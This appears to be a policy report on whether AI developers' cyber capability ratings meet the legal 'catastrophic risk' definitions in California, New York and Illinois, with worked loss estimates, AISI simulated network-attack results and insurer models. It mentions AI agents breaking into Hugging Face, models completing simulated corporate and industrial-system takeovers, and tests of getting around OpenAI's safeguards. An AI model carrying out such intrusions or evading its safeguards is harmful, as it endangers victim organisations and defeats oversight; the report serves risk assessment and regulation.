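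This is good evidence that Astra has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" under section 22757.12(a)(2), but weaker evidence that its release posed such a risk, because OpenAI added safeguards. It restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, added monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity and trained Astra to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

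Those figures measure the model's refusals without the filters around it, so they do not mean that 8.5% of attackers would succeed. They are also weak evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. OpenAI would need to consider the model's abilities, its safeguards and the security of its weights together, then compare the remaining risk with the legal definition, to complete a statutory assessment. SB 53 requires a summary of that assessment by the model's release, and OpenAI could include it in the system card.

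### How other developers connect their levels to the law

Other companies' frameworks also do not connect a cyber level to the legal figures. Anthropic's cyber tiers are part of the framework it publishes to comply with SB 53, but its announcement of that framework does not define them or show how a tier relates to 51 casualties or $1 billion.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 capability level included expected harm, which made it closer to the statutory approach than a list of hacking tasks would be. But it did not quantify "severe" harm, so a model that added $300 million of expected harm might or might not have qualified. Expected harm can also come from many small attacks, so even a $1 billion threshold would not have matched the single-incident rule.

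Meta's 2025 framework described specific outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected company network, but the damage to such a company could be $2 million or $2 billion. Its separate outcome for large-scale fraud was closer to the legal idea of theft and mentioned widespread economic damage, but it set no threshold.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 used the same $1 billion figure that California later enacted, but applied it to users' requests. A request can come from a criminal who stays in charge throughout, so xAI's category also included attacks that the statutory clause probably excludes.

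To properly connect a capability level to catastrophic risk under the statutes, a developer would need to give an explanation as well as a number. For example, it could write that a model at its third tier can, without supervision, attack thousands of companies through shared software, and that such an attack could plausibly destroy more than $1 billion of data and equipment. The developer would also have to say whether it counts lost income as property loss and how it groups the victims into incidents. Readers who disagreed with the estimate would still know what the developer had assessed.

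### Could high levels discourage honest ratings?

A higher rating may delay a release, require new safeguards and give critics a promise to hold the developer to. After a disaster, victims could cite the rating as proof that the developer knew about the danger. A committee unsure whether to rate a model High or Critical therefore has a reason to choose High.

California's evidence rules could make this worse. They generally prevent a claimant from proving negligence by pointing to precautions a company took after an accident, but they don't protect precautions taken before it. If a company raised its rating in March, the rating could be used against it in a lawsuit over an attack in April. If it waited until May, it might be able to keep the change out of evidence.

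thezvi made a related criticism of SB 53. In his view, the law makes it possible to hold OpenAI to its promises, but it also punishes the company for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A competitor with a vaguer framework would have had less to violate. He also thought the fines too small to justify delaying GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day. On that view, publicity about a violation is a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

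Johnston took nearly the opposite view. He told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low minimum standard, because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. A developer that finds a promise too strict can publish a revised framework and its reasons for the change. Excusing companies that fail to do so would remove one of the few binding duties in the law.

OpenAI's record does not show how strong the incentive to underrate models is. The company announced its concern about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, which suggests it was willing to accept a burdensome label. It did not answer the same question about the Hugging Face models. A high rating can also advertise a model's skill, and chief executive Sam Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating himself.

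Rules that apply equally to competitors could reduce the disadvantage of an honest rating. OpenAI asked California for additional rules in August. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the request as a break with the usual assumption that companies prefer less regulation. But the monitoring duty OpenAI proposed would not give companies a common cyber level, so a developer with strict definitions could still look more dangerous than one with lenient ones.

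California and New York could ask developers for two separate findings. The first would state the model's capability level and whether the developer had confirmed it or only been unable to rule it out. The second would state whether the model posed a catastrophic risk with its safeguards in place, and why. Developers could then use precautionary capability ratings without appearing to admit that a model posed a catastrophic risk under the statutes, but they could not use those ratings to avoid answering whether it did.

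### What Illinois's auditors could check

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors. An auditor with access to internal records could check much of what the public cannot verify. It could compare test scores with the thresholds the developer set in advance, read the safety committee's reasoning and confirm that the promised safeguards were working on the day of release.

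In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, it would matter when the company adopted the narrower reading. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. That explanation would be more convincing if internal records showed that staff had applied the narrower reading for months. But if they showed that the company adopted it only after discovering that the safeguards were not ready, an auditor would have good grounds to report a violation.

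An auditor could also check whether a developer applies uneven standards of proof. A developer might assume that its model has dangerous hacking skills, where the required safeguards are ready, but assume that it lacks dangerous autonomy, where they are not. Each decision could look reasonable on its own, so the auditor might see the pattern only by reading both sets of records together.

Auditors would find it much harder to check whether a cyber capability level matches the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois act gives no method for converting hacking skill into casualties or property loss, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether the High level should start at a lower level of skill. They could still report whether the developer had compared its level with the definition, and whether its published summary matched the reasoning in its files.

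## Estimating the chance of a billion-dollar attack from capability tests

To compare a capability level with the state definition, an auditor would need to know how likely the model is to cause a loss of more than $1 billion in one incident. Hacking tests don't give that probability, but a developer can estimate it by combining test scores with assumptions about attackers, victims and losses. The result tends to depend most on the assumptions with the least evidence. Researchers have published several such estimates since 2025.

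### From a test score to a loss

If a model completes a simulated break-in half the time, the damage it could do in the real world still depends on how many criminal groups use it, how often each group attacks, how often those attacks succeed and how much each success costs the victim. The developer then has to compare its estimate of that damage with the damage the same groups would have done without the model.

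If 400 groups each make five attempts a year and 10% of the attempts succeed, there are 200 successful attacks a year. The rate that matters for the legal threshold is:

attacks above $1 billion a year = successful attacks a year × share that cost more than $1 billion

A model can increase the number of successful attacks by drawing in new groups of attackers, speeding up existing ones or improving their success rate. It can also make very large losses more common, for example by helping attackers break into a supplier that thousands of companies share. A hacking test mainly provides evidence about the success rate.

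### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Assume that 200 attacks a year cost at least $1 million each, and that their losses follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The share of attacks that cost more than x is:

P(loss > x) = ($1 million / x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer, so 1 attack in 1,000 costs more than $1 billion. With 200 attacks a year, attacks that large happen 0.2 times a year, or once every five years on average.

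If a model increases the number of attacks by half, the rate rises to 0.3. The model has added 0.1 a year. If the attacks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one added billion-dollar attack in a given year is:

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If the number of attacks stays at 200 but the exponent falls to 0.8, about 1 attack in 250 costs more than $1 billion, and the rate of such attacks rises to about 0.8 a year.

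| Case | Attacks a year | Exponent | Rate above $1 billion | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 200 | 1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| More attacks | 300 | 1 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Larger losses | 200 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Both | 300 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 70% |

A model would have to quadruple the number of attacks to have the same effect as this change in the exponent. The estimate is also much more sensitive to errors in the exponent than to errors in the number of attacks. If the developer overestimates the number of attacks by 10%, the estimate is 10% too high, but an error of 0.1 in the exponent roughly doubles or halves it.

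The legal conditions then reduce the rate. Suppose that 30% of the added billion-dollar attacks run without meaningful human oversight, and that half of those still exceed $1 billion after a court excludes lost income. The added rate then falls from 0.1 to 0.015 a year, or about a 1.5% chance each year. The starting rate would be higher than 0.1 if a developer had to count every attack its model carries out, including those that would have happened anyway.

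### How rare are billion-dollar events?

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tested whether a power law fits cyber events that hit more than one organization. They used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims they had from each year, because deductibles and policy limits make insurance payments a poor guide to total losses.

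A power law was statistically plausible. Events became five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85. In the worked example, that range would raise the estimated number of billion-dollar attacks from 0.2 a year to between 0.6 and 1.6.

Victim counts are only a rough substitute for dollar losses. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that two events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost. If the average cost per victim rises with the size of the event, the exponent for dollar losses is even lower than the one they found for victim counts.

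They also relied on an earlier dataset of 24 events over 30 years that each cost at least $800 million, an average of 0.8 a year. This rate is a useful check on any forecast, but it overstates how often attacks have met the legal damage threshold, because the dataset includes the faulty CrowdStrike update, which was not an attack, and measures economic loss, much of which may not be property loss.

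Older studies also found that very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per event. If dollar losses had the same exponent, that margin of error alone would put the rate in the example anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2 a year.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined monetary losses from 2008 to 2020 and found exponents below 1. With such an exponent, the mathematical average loss is infinite because rare disasters outweigh all other losses. An analyst can calculate a finite average by assuming a maximum loss, but the result depends on the maximum chosen. In the example with an exponent of 0.8, the average attack costs about $12 million if the maximum is $1 billion and $36 million if it is $100 billion.

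This is a problem for any method based on expected harm. The chance of exceeding $1 billion does not depend on a maximum loss in the same way, so it is easier to define and better matches the statutes. But all these exponents come from past events, and none shows how AI would change the distribution.

### What the simulated network attack measures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called "The Last Ones" because hacking puzzles measure skills one at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps. The test has 32 steps, from exploring a simulated corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to finish it (Bowley, 2026, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*).

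| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects most of these results. GPT-4o had a smaller computing budget than the other models, so its score is not fully comparable. Models do better with more computing power, and scores were still rising at the largest budget tested.

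The later score for Mythos Preview came from a newer version of the model. AISI reported that this version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), so it is more relevant to physical harm than a simulated attack on an office network. All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra.

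Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a score of 2 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. A developer that entered 20% into the formula as if it were exact would hide most of that uncertainty.

The test also omits much of what makes a real attack difficult. Bowley notes that the model started inside a network with no active security monitoring or defensive tools. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* adds that testers gave the model explicit instructions. A criminal would first have to break into the network, and the victim's staff might then notice the intrusion, disconnect machines and restore files from backups.

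A 60% score therefore does not mean that 60% of attacks on real companies would succeed. The rate could be far lower against a bank with a full-time security team, or close to 60% against a small company with no monitoring. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a real company, but one attack is not enough to estimate a success rate. The test score is also no evidence of how large the loss would be.

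### SaferAI's nine attack scenarios

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published the most detailed attempt to connect test scores with losses. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked a set of hacking tasks to the chance of success at one step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method to nine complete scenarios, ranging from an amateur's invoice fraud to a state stealing missile designs.

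For each scenario, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. They calculated the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and multiplying the chances of completing each one. Modest help at every step can therefore greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If a model raises the chance of success at each of four steps from 70% to 80%, the overall chance rises from 24% to 41%.

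Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how these numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking tasks. They gave a best guess with high and low values, discussed their answers and estimated again. A simulation combined the answers into a range of yearly losses.

The human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. The prompt, reproduced in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), told the model that it had been overconfident in the past.

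Expected losses were higher in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best models of late 2025 than when they had no useful AI. The increase was largest for invoice fraud. In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios, which had no human experts, may therefore be too low, although nobody knows which group was more accurate.

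The scenario that best fits the $1 billion threshold is sabotage of a large American electricity company, which cuts power to about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in direct economic loss. The estimates for this scenario came entirely from the simulated experts. Even a reliable estimate would need adjusting before a developer used it under SB 53, because much of the loss from a power cut would be lost income and spoiled plans rather than damaged property.

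The models estimate expected yearly damage, not the probability that damage will exceed a particular amount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer that probability, and that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail. They assume that attackers can get around all safeguards and leave out improvements in defence. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

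### From $67.9 billion of expected harm to one large attack

Anterola and colleagues, writing in July 2026, used AISI's network test instead of simpler hacking tasks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided that among ten types of attack. They then made assumptions about how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would increase the number and success rate of attacks of each type.

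The estimated added harm was $67.9 billion a year if the model was publicly available through an online interface. About 73% of this came from phishing, fraud and other attacks that need little skill. The estimate fell to $0.32 billion if access was limited to vetted users, but the size of that reduction was assumed, not measured from any company's safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues warn that a yearly total is not the same as SB 53's single-incident test. Their table implies that the model adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. But an average successful attack costs more than $1 billion in only two of their ten categories, critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks. In those two, the model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or about a 0.3% chance of an added attack in any given year.

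That 0.3% probably understates the legal risk, because it treats every attack in a category as if it cost the average amount. The table also adds 4,500 successful attacks a year on large companies, with an average cost of $4 million. If 1 in 10,000 of those cost more than $1 billion, they would add 0.45 such attacks a year, or a 36% chance of at least one. The network test doesn't help a developer choose between the 0.3% and 36% estimates.

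Other parts of the calculation are also uncertain. The table implies that, without AI, there would be 7.2 attacks a year, nine times the historical rate of events above $800 million, with an average cost of at least $3 billion. Some governments and companies may hide their losses, but probably not enough to explain the difference. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues used the 60% success rate from AISI's test, while their own step-by-step calculation gave 8.4%. They describe the sevenfold gap as an open question.

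Their main proposal, which does not depend on these dollar figures, is to require every developer to apply stronger safeguards once a model can complete the full network attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. This would create a common capability threshold, which the EU Code lacks. It would be easier to audit than a damage forecast, but it would not settle the statutory question.

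### Insurers' catastrophe models

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate large cyber losses, but their published figures often don't include the probability of those losses, which a developer also needs to know. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) reported three scenarios by the broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling company CyberCube. A long cloud outage could cost insurers $14.3 billion, a theft from a large email provider $19 billion and a large-scale data loss more than $22 billion. These scenarios show only that losses far above $1 billion are plausible.

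CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* gives a 25% chance that insurers' loss ratio (the share of premiums they pay out in claims) will rise 10 percentage points above plan, and a 10% chance that it will rise 20 points. However, thousands of ordinary ransomware claims could produce such a rise without any single attack causing $1 billion in damage.

These models may also fit AI attacks poorly. In 2026, CyberCube's *AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* called on catastrophe modellers to start including AI in their work. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a white paper by AXIS, Gallagher, Moody's and Munich Re, describes deliberate attacks on many clients as the "missing link" of existing models. AI agents could make such attacks more common because they can break into companies one by one, without needing a flaw that all the victims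 share.

A specialist quoted in Actuarial Review said that if an attacker went from 10 attacks a week to 100, insurers might start to see the losses as an "aggregation", their word for many claims with a common source. A court would still have to decide whether 100 separate break-ins were a single incident.

### What probability makes a risk "material"?

The state acts set no minimum probability, and no court has supplied one. The closest comparison is in securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger was material to investors depended on both its probability and its size. By that approach, a 0.1% yearly chance of a loss might be immaterial if the loss were $1 billion but material if it were $100 billion.

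Other fields use fixed probability thresholds. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should have only a 0.5% chance of happening, or 1 in 200. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the yearly chance of severe reactor core damage below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The 1.5% chance in the worked example exceeds both thresholds, while the 0.3% implied by Anterola and colleagues' averages falls between them.

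A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss would be hard to call immaterial, because it adds up to almost 5% over five years. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance means an expected loss of only $10,000 a year, and if that counted as "material", the word would exclude very little. The disputed cases lie between these two probabilities. The period also matters, because a stolen copy of the model could remain in use even if the developer withdrew its own service after a year.

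Expert surveys do not settle how likely a catastrophe must be for a risk to count as material. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or about 2% a year. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion of damage. If a regulator accepted those estimates, most of the risks would easily count as material. But the survey asked about AI as a whole, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing.

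### Would the estimates stand up in court?

California judges must exclude expert opinion that is too speculative. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental implant company claimed between $200 million and more than $1 billion in lost profits, based on an expert's forecast of its future market share. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude that testimony. An expert who put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack somewhere between 0.3% and 36% would face the same objection.

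Courts in New York and Illinois ask whether specialists generally accept a new scientific method. A developer could cite several papers to argue that specialists do not generally accept methods for estimating the chance of a billion-dollar attack from capability tests. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes estimates of the likelihood of cyber losses as still largely qualitative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little research on risk estimates for advanced AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours networks of linked probabilities, but concludes that no single benchmark can determine whether a model has crossed an intolerable level of risk.

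The Attorney General would not always need an exact probability. If a company's own staff estimated a 2% to 20% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack and the company said publicly that its model posed no catastrophic risk, the width of the range would not help its defence, because even 2% is probably material. If the range was 0.01% to 5%, the company could more easily argue that its statement was reasonable. The estimates are therefore precise enough to show that an assessment was clearly unreasonable, but not to decide a close case.

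A regulator can also use an estimate that would be too uncertain for a penalty case. New York's new office could ask developers to publish the number of attackers, success rate and loss distribution they assumed, and to show how the estimate changes with a different exponent for that distribution. Readers could then see which assumption made one company's risk look smaller than another's. They could not make this comparison under Measure 3.4 of the EU Code if a developer described its risk in words rather than numbers.

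Better estimates would require data on actual attacks, including the many that cause little damage, because those smaller attacks help estimate the exponent. Anterola and colleagues expect incident reports under SB 53 and the EU AI Act to become a valuable source, but California's current rules leave out most break-ins, so its reports will add little. Insurers' claims records are a better source for now, as Henderson and colleagues demonstrated, although researchers would also need data on victims' uninsured losses to estimate damage in dollars.
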